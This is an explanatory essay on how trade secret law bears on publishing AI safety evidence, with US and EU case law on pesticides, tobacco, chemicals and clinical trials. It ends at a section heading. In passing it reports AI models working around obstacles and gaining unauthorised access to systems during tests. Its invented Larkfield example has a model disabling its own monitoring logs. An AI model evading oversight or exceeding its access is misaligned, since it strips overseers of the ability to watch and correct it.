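# Trade Secret Law and the Public Disclosure of AI Safety Evidence

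## What a trade secret is and which AI safety evidence can be one

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Examples include recipes, source code, customer lists and manufacturing processes. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) depend on this protection, and they also hold most of the safety evidence about their systems, meaning the evaluation results, incident records, risk assessments and internal research that bear on how dangerous a system is. Some of this evidence meets the legal definition of a trade secret, but much of it does not, and companies often have other reasons to withhold it.

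One document can contain both kinds of information. For example, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes "concerning actions to work around obstacles" and that the company had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The report also covers how staff checked the model's training environments and monitored its training data. Readers need that material to judge how far to trust the conclusions, and a competitor would want it for other purposes. Anthropic chose to publish the report. Another company might find a similar behaviour, trace it to an unusual training technique of its own, and record both facts in one report.

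Unless a statute requires publication, that company needs no legal ground to withhold the report. Trade secret law starts to matter when an employee, an outside evaluator or a journalist wants to disclose it, or when a government orders the company to publish it.

### The legal test

Federal and state law both protect trade secrets in the United States. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA) gives owners a civil claim in federal court, and its definition of a trade secret appears in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). State law mostly follows the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a 1979 model statute amended in 1985. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reproduces its text and official comments. The European Union's test is in Article 2 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive. All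 of these texts require secrecy, value that comes from secrecy, and reasonable measures to preserve it, though their wording differs slightly. The model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, lists these as separate elements and adds that facts an employee has only memorised can qualify.

Under the DTSA, information can be a trade secret only if it is not generally known to, or readily ascertainable by, people who could profit from it. Until 2016, the federal definition referred to "the public" instead. The comments to the Uniform Act give the example of a method of casting metal that is unknown to the public but known to every foundry, which is not a trade secret. Similarly, a training technique that all the large AI developers use is not a trade secret. An unusual combination of published techniques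 may still qualify, since the EU directive protects information that is secret in the "precise configuration and assembly of its components".

Information meets the value element only if it has economic value because others lack it. Hrdy (2023), in *Independent Economic Value*, notes that the EU, China and the main international treaty on intellectual property all have a similar requirement. In separate work on American cases, Hrdy sorts the ways a claim can fail this requirement: the value may be too small, of the wrong type, wrongly timed, or caused by something other than secrecy. Hrdy warns that courts that skip the inquiry risk giving trade secret status to information that is merely confidential. Dickinson makes a related complaint in *The Vanishing Economics of Trade Secret Value*, which is that courts let owners prove value with evidence such as development costs, which show what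 the owner spent but little about what a competitor would gain. On this view, spending a million dollars on an evaluation does not by itself make the result a trade secret.

The reasonable measures requirement is the easiest for a well-run company to meet. The comments to the Uniform Act mention telling employees that a secret exists, limiting access to those who need it, and controlling entry to the plant. Courts do not demand extreme or unduly expensive precautions. Controlled sharing does not end protection, so a developer can show a report to an outside evaluator under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing specified information.

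The test does not cover the secret's effect on anyone else. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) compares it with patent law, where the novelty requirement tends to exclude patents that would not benefit society. The elements of trade secrecy reflect only the secret's value to its holder. A firm's efforts to guard a document show that disclosure would hurt the firm, whether the document describes a clever algorithm or proves that the algorithm discriminates.

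### Misappropriation, remedies and untested claims

A trade secret gives the company that owns it a claim against misappropriation, which means acquiring the secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent after obtaining it improperly or under a duty of secrecy. People who get the secret through others can also be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their source owed such a duty. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy. Independent discovery and reverse engineering are lawful, so the owner does not have a monopoly on the information.

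An outside researcher who probes a public chatbot and discovers a dangerous behaviour has not misappropriated a trade secret, even if the developer's unpublished report describes the same behaviour. The chatbot's terms of use may still forbid the probing, but that is a matter of contract. An employee who gives the unpublished report to a newspaper has breached a duty of secrecy, and if the contents qualify as a trade secret, the disclosure is misappropriation unless an exception applies. US law gives immunity for confidential reports to officials. Article 5 of the EU directive goes further, protecting disclosures that exercise freedom of expression or that reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity in the general public interest. But a model can behave dangerously without any wrongdoing by its developer, so an employee who reveals an alarming test result might have to rely on the directive's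 vaguer exception for "a legitimate interest".

In the United States, *18 U.S.C. § 1836. Civil proceedings* allows a court to issue an injunction against actual or threatened misappropriation. The court may also award the owner's actual loss plus any further unjust enrichment of the defendant, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may add exemplary damages of up to twice that amount. The owner must sue within three years of when it discovered, or should have discovered, the misappropriation. Trade secret theft is also a crime, and the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* lists a maximum prison term of ten years, or fifteen when the theft benefits a foreign entity.

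No office examines trade secrets before the law protects them. A company decides for itself what to call a secret, and its decision holds until somebody contests it. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, points out that firms therefore have an incentive to treat every arguable secret as a real one. The people best placed to object are often employees, who would risk an injunction, damages and legal costs to find out whether the company was right. The company risks much less, because under the DTSA it pays the other side's legal fees only if it made the claim in bad faith, and an arguable claim that fails was not necessarily made in bad faith.

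European practice has the same weakness. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, observe that courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret after the fact, in litigation between unequal parties. But Margoni and King also cite a survey of decisions across EU member states in which judges routinely rejected loose claims, such as the claim that "all company information" was a trade secret.

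### Four grounds for withholding

A company may have several reasons for not publishing safety evidence. Trade secrecy is the only one that can amount to a claim of property, and whether it does depends on the jurisdiction. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) contrasts the United States, which treats trade secrets as intellectual property, with the EU, which gives their holders no exclusive right.

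A company can also protect information by contract, separately from trade secret law. An NDA can cover information that would fail every element of the trade secret test, but it binds only the people who signed it, and the company can release them from it. Anthropic partly did this in 2026 when it hired METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate incidents in which Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets its employees share confidential information with the investigators.

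The security risk of disclosing information, or the risk of misuse, depends on what a malicious reader could do with it, not on its commercial value. Instructions for defeating a model's safeguards may be dangerous to publish even if they are worth nothing to a competitor, while a pricing plan may be a trade secret with no bearing on anyone's safety. The state transparency bills that Hattingh reviewed list public safety, national security and cybersecurity as grounds for redaction alongside trade secrets.

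The remaining motive for secrecy is reputation, which companies seldom cite openly. Fear of embarrassment does not by itself create a trade secret. In *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, Graves and Katyal (2021) collect cases in which they think reputation was the real motive. In a sex discrimination lawsuit, Microsoft tried to keep data on the diversity of its workforce confidential, partly because outsiders might misconstrue them. A special master, appointed by the court to rule on such disputes, distinguished strategies that competitors could use from data that could only damage Microsoft's reputation. In another dispute, companies told the US Department of Labor that counts of workplace injuries would let competitors work out their staffing and flow of orders, although the rules already required employers to post the same reports at work. Graves and Katyal have "little doubt" that the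 companies wanted to avoid bad press. That is an inference about motive, but the harm the companies claimed plainly did not match the information they wanted to withhold.

A company may cite several of these grounds for withholding one paragraph, and it helps to separate them because their remedies differ. If the concern is trade secrecy, an editor can often remove the method and leave the finding. If the concern is misuse, the risk may pass once engineers fix the flaw. If a contract bars disclosure, the other party's consent removes the bar.

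### How the test applies to AI safety evidence

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the clearest trade secrets in the industry. Whoever has them can run the model without paying for its training, and developers guard them closely. A company that releases its weights for download gives up the claim. Unpublished training methods have nearly as strong a claim, unless competitors have found the same methods themselves. Margoni and King write that a huge training set of public web pages is usually too diffuse and too accessible to qualify, but the developer's method of selecting the pages has a better claim. So do proprietary collections such as annotated medical images.

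Evaluation procedures fall in between. A company that runs a published benchmark in the usual way has nothing to protect. Hattingh, by contrast, describes a new and efficient testing procedure that any competitor could copy after learning its basic premise. Even a one-sentence summary of such a procedure might reveal the secret, and a developer could lawfully redact all of it.

Claims over evaluation results are generally weaker. Once a model is on sale, competitors can buy access and test it, which is a proper means of learning how it behaves. But under the comments to the Uniform Act, a secret can survive if reverse engineering it is slow and expensive, and some evaluations take months of specialist work. Claims over results on unreleased models are stronger. Hattingh notes that the mere fact that a developer has achieved some capability could be a trade secret, and a safety evaluation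 may record that fact.

The network configuration recorded in an incident log might be useful to a competitor, but the fact that a model broke into a computer system on a certain date seldom is. A company can therefore disclose a lot about an incident without revealing the kind of detail that might help a competitor. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and gives the cause, a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment.

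Knowledge that an approach fails may well qualify as a trade secret. The Uniform Act is meant to cover information of "negative" value, such as expensive research proving that a process will not work, because a competitor who knows the result saves the cost of repeating the research. Evidence that a safety technique fails fits this description well. Other developers also need that evidence, since one of them may be relying on the same technique. The secret is valuable to its owner because rivals are still making the mistake, which is also why keeping it secret is dangerous.

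The law is less settled on whether a bare finding of danger can qualify. A company could argue from the text of the DTSA that it does, because the statute refers to people who can obtain economic value from the "disclosure or use" of information, and a competitor could profit by telling customers that a rival's model deceives its users. European law also offers some support, since a recital (an explanatory passage) in the directive treats information as commercially valuable where disclosure would harm the holder's "business or financial interests".

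In most cases, the better reading goes against the company. The recital explains Article 2 but does not replace it, and Article 2 requires value "because it is secret". Customers who leave after reading about a defect are reacting to the defect. Hrdy's category of causation failures and the special master's distinction in the Microsoft case both support this reading, although a special master's ruling in one lawsuit is weak authority for a whole industry. But if a rival can learn from the finding which safeguard to fix or which training method to avoid, the finding also has competitive value, and the harm to reputation does not cancel it. Buccafusco and colleagues doubt that any adjustment of the elements would screen out harmful technical secrets, because the information is often costly to produce and truly valuable. Stricter courts could reject claims that rest on embarrassment alone, but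 they would still have to protect a dangerous technique that works.

### An invented report, line by line

In the fictional report below, a developer called Larkfield has tested a model before release and found that it sometimes disables the logs that let staff monitor it. The middle column applies if Larkfield has kept the report under tight control, so only secrecy and value are in question.

| Line in Larkfield's report | Trade secret? | What Larkfield could publish |
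|---|---|---|
| "In 41 of 500 coding tasks the model switched off its monitoring logs." | Weak claim. The line describes behaviour and contains no technique. | The line as it stands. |
| "The rate was 1% until we added a training bonus, weighted at 0.3, for finishing within 40 steps." | Strong claim for the design of the bonus, if rivals do not know it. | "The rate rose about eightfold after a training change that rewarded speed." |
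| "We used a public benchmark and 60 scenarios from our own generator." | No claim for the benchmark; a plausible one for how the generator works. | The number of scenarios, an example, the scoring rule and the margin of error. |
| "Removing bad episodes from the training data did not help, in three separate runs." | Strong claim, as knowledge of a failed approach. | "One attempted remedy failed, and the behaviour persists." |
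| "On 3 March an internal copy switched off logging on our main cluster for 50 minutes. A billing alert revealed it." | Weak claim for the event. Details of the cluster raise a security concern. | The date, the duration, the consequences and how staff found out. |
| "This prompt triggers the behaviour nine times in ten." (The prompt follows.) | Doubtful claim. The main ground is misuse. | That a reliable trigger exists; the prompt itself after a fix. |
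| "The contractor that ran the tests may not discuss them." | No claim. The restriction comes from a contract. | The contractor's own account, once Larkfield consents. |
| "Customers will be alarmed if this comes out before the launch." | No claim. The concern is reputation. | The line adds no evidence of danger, so readers lose nothing without it. |

The public version still describes most of the danger. A reader would learn what the model does, how often, that it has already happened inside the company, and that a remedy failed. But two of the rewritten lines leave out important details. Outsiders could not check Larkfield's explanation that the speed bonus caused the problem, and even the vague phrase "rewarded speed" might give a competitor an idea. The line about the failed remedy no longer names it, so another developer that relies on that remedy would get no warning.

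### Reasons to protect and reasons to disclose

The standard argument for protecting trade secrets is that protection encourages investment. Buccafusco and colleagues give the example of a music service that spends millions of dollars on an algorithm to match songs to moods. Patent and copyright law would probably not protect the algorithm, and if a departing employee could take it to a competitor, the service might never build it. The EU directive adds that theft and espionage are growing risks, and that legal protection makes companies more willing to share knowledge with research partners. Publication is also irreversible, because no court can make competitors forget a training method.

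Companies can also argue that engineers may write less in incident logs they expect the public to read, and that a company has a reason to look less hard for dangers if it must publish every one it finds. This is a serious objection to publishing raw internal records, but it does little to support a trade secret claim, because trade secret law protects information according to its value to rivals, regardless of how frankly staff recorded it. A legal duty to test would also answer part of the objection, since companies could no longer avoid bad news by not looking for it.

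But buyers and governments cannot judge a technology without knowing its properties. Morten, a law professor at New York University, argues that trade secrecy in its present broad form harms the markets it should serve by restricting information about how safe and reliable products are. Often nobody can tell whether a secret is harmful until someone other than its owner has examined it, but disclosing it widely for that purpose destroys the secret. Buccafusco and colleagues call this the information paradox. A judge or agency can examine the secret in confidence but may lack the staff to do the analysis. Disclosure also lets others hold a company to its own account of the risks.

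The investment argument is strong for weights and training methods but much weaker for a finding such as Larkfield's 41 tasks in 500, which the company did not produce to sell. Both Kilic and Hattingh conclude that the law needs an exception for information of high enough public interest. In Hattingh's version, a company could not cite trade secrecy to withhold what the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk. Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, expect such exceptions to be uncertain, too broad and ineffective, and would rather give third parties a role in deciding what becomes public. An exception would easily cover Larkfield's test result, but it is harder to write one that settles in advance whether the public needs the name of the remedy that failed.

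## How courts and regulators handled secret safety data before AI, 1974 to 2020

Makers of pesticides, cigarettes, industrial chemicals and medicines kept test results and recipes secret long before AI companies did. In the United States, two bodies of law applied when someone wanted this material published. Public records law determines whether an agency may refuse a request for a company's information. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, determines whether a government must pay for publishing a trade secret.

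### Public records and the competitive harm test

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, anyone can request records from a US federal agency. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that it obtained from a person and that is "privileged or confidential". Congress did not define "confidential", and the word's meaning matters a great deal for safety evidence because a company's risk assessment might count as confidential without meeting the test for a trade secret.

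In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that business information was confidential only if its release would probably make similar information harder for the government to obtain in the future, or would substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. In 1983 the court added that the harm had to come from competitors using the information, so embarrassing publicity did not count. Other appeals courts adopted versions of the competitive harm test, which lasted until the Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

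In 1992, in a case about nuclear safety, the federal appeals court in Washington made a large exception to the requirement to show competitive harm. An industry body had written reports on incidents at nuclear power plants and shared them with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission kept them private. An advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked for copies. The court held that an agency can withhold information that a company provides voluntarily if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The exception encourages companies to keep sending voluntary reports, which they could stop doing if they expected publication, but it also denies the reports to people who live near the plants.

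Exemption 4 permits but does not require an agency to withhold trade secrets. Under the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1905, however, federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets they learned through their work, unless a law authorises the disclosure. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the Act covers an agency's official decisions to release information as well as leaks. An official who wants to release a company's secret test data therefore needs a law that authorises it.

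### Pesticide data and *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

In 1978, Congress passed a law allowing public disclosure of pesticide safety data, and the chemical company Monsanto challenged it. The Supreme Court decided the challenge in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), still the leading case on whether a government may publish trade secrets.

A company must register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it in the United States, and it must support its application with test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted. It used the data to develop more products, and it guarded the data closely because competitors could have done the same.

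Until October 1972, the pesticide statute prohibited the disclosure of formulas but did not mention health and safety tests. From then until September 1978, companies could mark material as a trade secret when they submitted it, and the EPA could neither publish that material nor use it to assess a competitor's application without the company's consent. The EPA thought this protection covered little more than formulas and manufacturing processes, but companies sued and persuaded several courts that it covered any test data that met the general definition of a trade secret. As a result, the EPA could not publish much of the evidence behind its decisions, and the lawsuits nearly stopped the registration of new pesticides.

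The 1978 law set separate rules for competitors' use of safety data and for disclosure to the public. A company that submitted data on a new active ingredient got ten years of exclusive use. Competitors could rely on most other data, but for fifteen years they had to offer the submitter compensation, and an arbitrator set the amount if the companies could not agree. The law opened all health, safety and environmental data to qualified members of the public, even if the data were trade secrets. Manufacturing processes and some details of inert ingredients stayed secret unless the EPA found that disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk of injury. The EPA could not give submitted data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent.

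A district court ruled for Monsanto and blocked the new provisions, reasoning that a product's label and the EPA's decision to register it could give the public all the assurance it needed. The Supreme Court replied that Congress decides how much disclosure the public needs, and observed that publication provides a check on the EPA's decisions.

The justices agreed that a trade secret is property under the Takings Clause if state law treats it as property. An owner can sell a trade secret or place it in a trust, and its value depends on the right to exclude others, which publication destroys. Courts decide whether a regulation takes property by considering the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and whether it interferes with the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations". The expectations were decisive in this case. A company could not rely on a mere hope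 of secrecy, so the Court asked what the government had promised when the company submitted its data.

For data submitted after September 1978, the government had promised only the protections in the new statute. Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell a regulated product. Publication was therefore not a taking, as long as the terms were rationally related to a legitimate government interest. The Court noted that Monsanto could have sold a pesticide only abroad if it valued the secrecy of its data more than the American market.

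Monsanto also lost its claim over data submitted before October 1972. The Court reasoned that nobody had promised confidentiality, and that a company in an industry that was heavily regulated and worried the public should have foreseen that the government might come to favour disclosure. The Trade Secrets Act did not help Monsanto, because it punishes only unauthorised disclosure and does not guarantee that Congress will never authorise it. Justice O'Connor (1984), in a partial dissent, found this puzzling. Before 1972, officials had a policy of keeping the data confidential, and she thought that a criminal penalty for disclosure gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 provision did.

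For data submitted between the two amendments, however, the statute had explicitly guaranteed confidentiality. If the EPA now published a trade secret that Monsanto had marked as such in those years, it would break that guarantee, which could be a taking. Under the same disclosure rule, the government could therefore owe compensation for a study submitted in 1975 but not for one submitted in 1979.

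Monsanto could not stop publication even of the 1975 study. Its remedy was to sue the United States for compensation afterwards under the Tucker Act. The Court found no constitutional fault in the pesticide law and lifted the district court's injunction, although Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of the law.

A footnote in the opinion is also relevant to whether a finding of danger, by itself, can be a trade secret. The Supreme Court explained that if publication reveals a pesticide's harmful side effects and sales fall, the company loses profits because the product is worth less to customers. The company has not lost an advantage over its competitors, so the loss cannot be the taking of a trade secret. The footnote concerns compensation, not the definition in today's trade secret statutes, but the same reasoning applies to both.

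### Cigarette ingredients and *Philip Morris v. Reilly*

In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in descending order of quantity. The state's health department could publish any of this information if it had a reasonable scientific basis for concluding that publication "could reduce risks to public health". It first had to ask the attorney general whether publication would be an unconstitutional taking. Under the regulations, the company would get sixty days' notice, during which it could change the recipe, withdraw the product from the state or sue.

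The tobacco companies sued at once. According to the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002), they had spent millions of dollars on formulas for brands that could be worth billions. Only a few employees at each company knew a complete formula, and suppliers delivered ingredients in packages that disguised the contents. Some companies had tried to reverse engineer each other's cigarettes and failed. The companies argued that a ranked list of ingredients would make copying much easier, and Massachusetts did not dispute this.

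Massachusetts also had serious reasons for its law. Most of the additives were approved for food, but the state wanted to know what they did when burned and when combined, and whether some increased nicotine delivery. The federal government collected only a combined industry-wide list, which did not show what was in any particular brand. Gregory Connolly, who ran the state's tobacco control programme, said in California Healthline's *Federal Appeals Court Overturns Mass. Law Allowing Health Officials To Disclose Ingredients* that the state would disclose only ingredients proven to pose health risks. The statute's standard, "could reduce risks", was looser.

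Three judges reheard the case after an earlier panel had ruled for Massachusetts. Two of them, Torruella and Selya, voted to strike down the ingredient provisions, but for different reasons. Holland & Knight (2004) note that Torruella agreed with the dissenting judge, Lipez, that courts should apply a three-part test like the one in *Monsanto*. Torruella thought Massachusetts failed it. Selya thought that publication destroys a trade secret and is therefore always a taking. Lipez would have waited to see what the state published and judged each disclosure separately, according to Casebriefs' *Philip Morris Inc v Reilly*, a study aid for law students.

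The lead opinion distinguished cigarettes from pesticides. Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), a summary in a database of tobacco litigation, gives two main reasons. First, the law was poorly tailored to its purpose, so its speculative gains for public health did not justify the enormous loss to companies whose secrets were revealed. Second, Massachusetts gave the companies no substantial benefit in return, and it could not require them to give up trade secrets in order to sell a legal product.

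*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) identifies this as the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The precedent is weak because the two judges in the majority gave different reasons and the ruling binds only federal courts in part of New England and Puerto Rico. But it shows that a state can lose even if it never promised secrecy. Hattingh reads the decision as inferring an expectation of secrecy from the way American law had traditionally treated tobacco recipes.

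The companies went to court only over publication of their ingredient lists. They complied when the same Massachusetts law required them to report each brand's nicotine yield, a measurement of what the product delivered, even though the state could publish it on the same terms. They also gave Texas ingredient lists for each brand in confidence, because Texas law prohibited the publication of any list that was a trade secret.

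### Industrial chemicals and fracking fluids

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a federal law on industrial chemicals, makes a similar distinction between safety results and manufacturing details. It generally denies confidential treatment to health and safety studies of chemicals on the market, but a company can still withhold the parts of a study that reveal how it makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture.

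The Toxic Substances Control Act's disclosure exception for health and safety studies worked less well than its wording suggests, because companies could claim that the name of the chemical was itself a secret. Readers could then learn that a substance caused tumours in rats but not which substance it was. The EPA had to challenge claims one at a time and seldom did. In 2016 Congress amended the Act so that companies must justify most claims when they make them. The EPA must now review nearly all claims over the identity of chemicals on the market and at least a quarter of the others, and most claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them.

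A separate federal law, passed in 1986 after the Bhopal disaster in India, requires companies to tell communities which hazardous chemicals they store and release. A company may withhold a chemical's specific name as a trade secret if it can substantiate the claim. Hattingh notes that the public can petition the government to challenge such a claim, so enforcement does not depend entirely on officials taking the initiative.

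States faced the same problem with hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which drillers pump water, sand and chemicals underground to release oil and gas. In 2010 Wyoming began to require drillers to tell the state which chemicals they used, but it let them ask the state's oil and gas commission to keep the names confidential. The commission granted many of these requests. Environmental groups sued, and in 2014 the Wyoming Supreme Court adopted a narrow definition of a trade secret and told the lower court to decide whether the names met it, without deferring to the commission. Texas also allows challenges, but only from state agencies with a relevant responsibility and from people who own the land at the well or next to it.

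Some state laws go further and override valid trade secrets. Hattingh cites a California statute that removes trade secret protection from certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania's storage tank rules, which can require disclosure of public health or environmental information even if it is a trade secret.

### A secret algorithm in court: *State v. Loomis*

The early disputes over secret algorithms arose in criminal courts, where defendants sought information about them. In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. It rated Loomis as high risk, and the judge referred to the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Northpointe, which sold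 COMPAS, treated it as a trade secret and would not reveal how the program weighed the answers used to calculate a score.

Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could see his scores and verify the answers behind them, many of which came from him or from public records. But the court ruled that a score could not determine the length of a sentence, and it required future reports to warn judges that Northpointe's claim of secrecy prevented them from learning how the program calculated the scores. Justice Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

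No judge ruled on whether the weights met the legal definition of a trade secret. The court accepted Northpointe's claim that they did and chose remedies that kept them secret. The main remedy was a warning to judges to be careful, which gave them no way of finding out whether a particular score was wrong.

Outsiders could still study what the program did. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared its predictions with later arrests and found, as Musser recounts, that the program was more likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants than for white ones. Northpointe disputed their method, and computer scientists later proved that when rates of rearrest differ between groups, no program can satisfy several intuitive measures of fairness at once. ProPublica did its analysis without the secret formula, using a large set of scores and outcomes that it obtained through public records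 law. A single defendant would rarely have the means to do the same.

### *Argus Leader* and the new meaning of "confidential"

The Supreme Court ended the competitive harm test in a case about food stamp data. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the US Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country received in food stamp payments. The department refused. After a trial, a district court found that publication might do the stores some competitive harm, because rivals could use the figures to choose locations and plan sales. It did not think the harm would be substantial, so it ordered disclosure. The department did not appeal, but the Food Marketing Institute, a trade association of grocers, joined the case and appealed.

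Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, found that dictionaries from the 1960s defined "confidential" as private or secret and did not mention competitive harm. The Supreme Court concluded that business information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information would lose its protection without that assurance. SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* gives the vote as 6–3. Justice Breyer, in a partial dissent that Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor joined, would have dropped the requirement of substantial competitive harm but still required the government to show some harm.

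The difference is large for safety evidence. Suppose a company reports an accident to a federal agency, and the report contains nothing a competitor could use. Before 2019, an agency that had required the report would have had difficulty withholding it under Exemption 4 unless publication threatened the agency's ability to get such information in the future. After *Argus Leader*, the agency may only need to show that the company keeps such reports private and that the agency promised to do the same, so its own promise can supply half of the justification for secrecy.

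A 2016 amendment to FOIA may limit the effect of the Court's decision. It allows agencies to withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The Court did not apply this provision because the newspaper had made its request years earlier. FOIA covers only federal agencies, and states can write specific exemptions into their own public records laws, as California did in 2025 for the AI incident reports it receives.

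### Clinical trial reports in Europe

European law on public records, by contrast, moved toward disclosure. Companies that apply to sell a drug submit detailed reports of their clinical trials to the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU. Researchers wanted these reports because journal articles often leave out unfavourable results. The agency began to release them on request, and in 2014 it adopted a policy of publishing reports for new applications without a request. Companies can propose redactions, but the agency decides whether to accept them.

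Two companies sued to stop the European Medicines Agency from releasing reports that it had agreed to disclose in response to requests. PTC Therapeutics wanted to protect a clinical study report on Translarna, a drug for a rare muscle disease, and MSD Animal Health wanted to protect toxicology studies of Bravecto, which kills fleas and ticks on dogs. The agency had redacted some passages, but the companies argued that the law should presume each report confidential in full. Advocate General Hogan, an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union, agreed with them.

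In January 2020 the court held that EU bodies may presume some kinds of document to be confidential, but do not have to. If the agency examines a report passage by passage, a company that objects must explain specifically how releasing a passage would harm its commercial interests. The risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not merely hypothetical, and a general statement that competitors might learn something is too vague. Even where the harm is real, EU law requires disclosure if there is an overriding public interest in it.

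Winning in court did not guarantee publication. The European Medicines Agency suspended most of its publication programme in 2018 because it was moving from London to Amsterdam and was short of staff, and it began to resume the programme only in 2023. Reviewing redactions line by line takes experts many hours, which a legislature has to fund.

### Design choices for AI disclosure laws

A legislature that wants companies to disclose safety evidence has to settle who decides what is secret, who must justify the decision, which evidence can never count as secret, and how much warning a company gets before publication. The regimes above settled these points differently.

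| Regime | Who decides | Who justifies what | Safety evidence that the law opens | Notice to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pesticides since 1978 | Congress sets the categories and the EPA applies them | The EPA must find an unreasonable risk before it publishes protected processes or ingredients | Test results and effects on health and the environment | The statute gives the terms before submission |
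| US industrial chemicals since 2016 | The EPA, which must review many claims | The company must support most claims when it files | Health and safety studies, apart from processes and mixture proportions | Usually 30 days before release |
| Massachusetts tobacco law (struck down in part) | The health department, after advice from the attorney general | The state needs a scientific basis for publication | Any reported information whose publication could reduce health risks | 60 days before release |
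| FOIA after *Argus Leader* | The agency, then a court | The agency must show that the information is confidential | None specifically | Usually before release, so that the company can object |
| EU clinical reports | The EMA, then a court | The company must show specific, foreseeable harm | Anything with an overriding public interest | The agency consults the company first |

Early notice that data may be disclosed is easy to give and helps protect disclosure from legal challenge. Under *Monsanto*, a company that submits evidence under a clear statute has little ground for complaint when the government later follows that statute. Musser advises legislators to avoid promising secrecy that they may later want to withdraw, and to give companies a way to claim compensation, so that a court has less reason to strike down the whole law. Who must justify secrecy probably has more effect than notice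 on what readers see. The chemical industry made broad secrecy claims for decades while the EPA had to challenge each one, and the European companies lost because they could not show specific harm from disclosure.

The analogy with AI is closest for the content of safety evidence. Pesticide law separates a product's effects from its manufacturing process, much as the rewritten Larkfield report separated findings from methods. A model's rate of dangerous behaviour resembles a cigarette's nicotine yield, and its training recipe resembles the list of ingredients. AI companies have a weaker claim than Monsanto had in one respect. Pesticide tests were valuable to competitors partly because the law required every manufacturer to submit such tests, and a competitor that could rely on Monsanto's would save the cost of running its own. No comparable rule in the United States lets one AI developer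 enter the market by relying on another's evaluation results.

AI companies have stronger arguments than their predecessors on several points. Monsanto received a registration in return for its data, but American AI developers do not need a licence to release a model. In a case about cigarettes, the First Circuit rejected the argument that access to a state's market is benefit enough. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court likewise refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for property. These questions are likely to matter in xAI's lawsuit against California over the disclosure of training data.

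AI developers also have fewer other legal protections. A drug company that publishes its trials usually still has a patent and a period in which competitors cannot rely on its data. Musser points out that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection for AI, and that even limited disclosures can help outsiders copy a model or plant harmful examples in its training data. Disclosing test results, however, seldom allows anyone to do either.

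A study of a cigarette recipe or a pesticide is still useful to the public after a long dispute, because these products can stay on the market for decades. The tobacco companies sued Massachusetts in 1996, and the final ruling came in 2002. A six-year delay would be a more serious problem for an AI safety report, because the developer would have replaced the model many times before anyone could read the report.

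## Confidentiality agreements and the right to report, 2016 to 2024

An employee can disclose safety evidence years before a court or an agency would order its publication. But most employees of AI companies have signed contracts that forbid this, and until 2025 no American statute specifically protected people who reported a danger from AI. Older rules about contracts, trade secrets, securities and employment determined what they could lawfully say.

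### What contracts add to trade secret law

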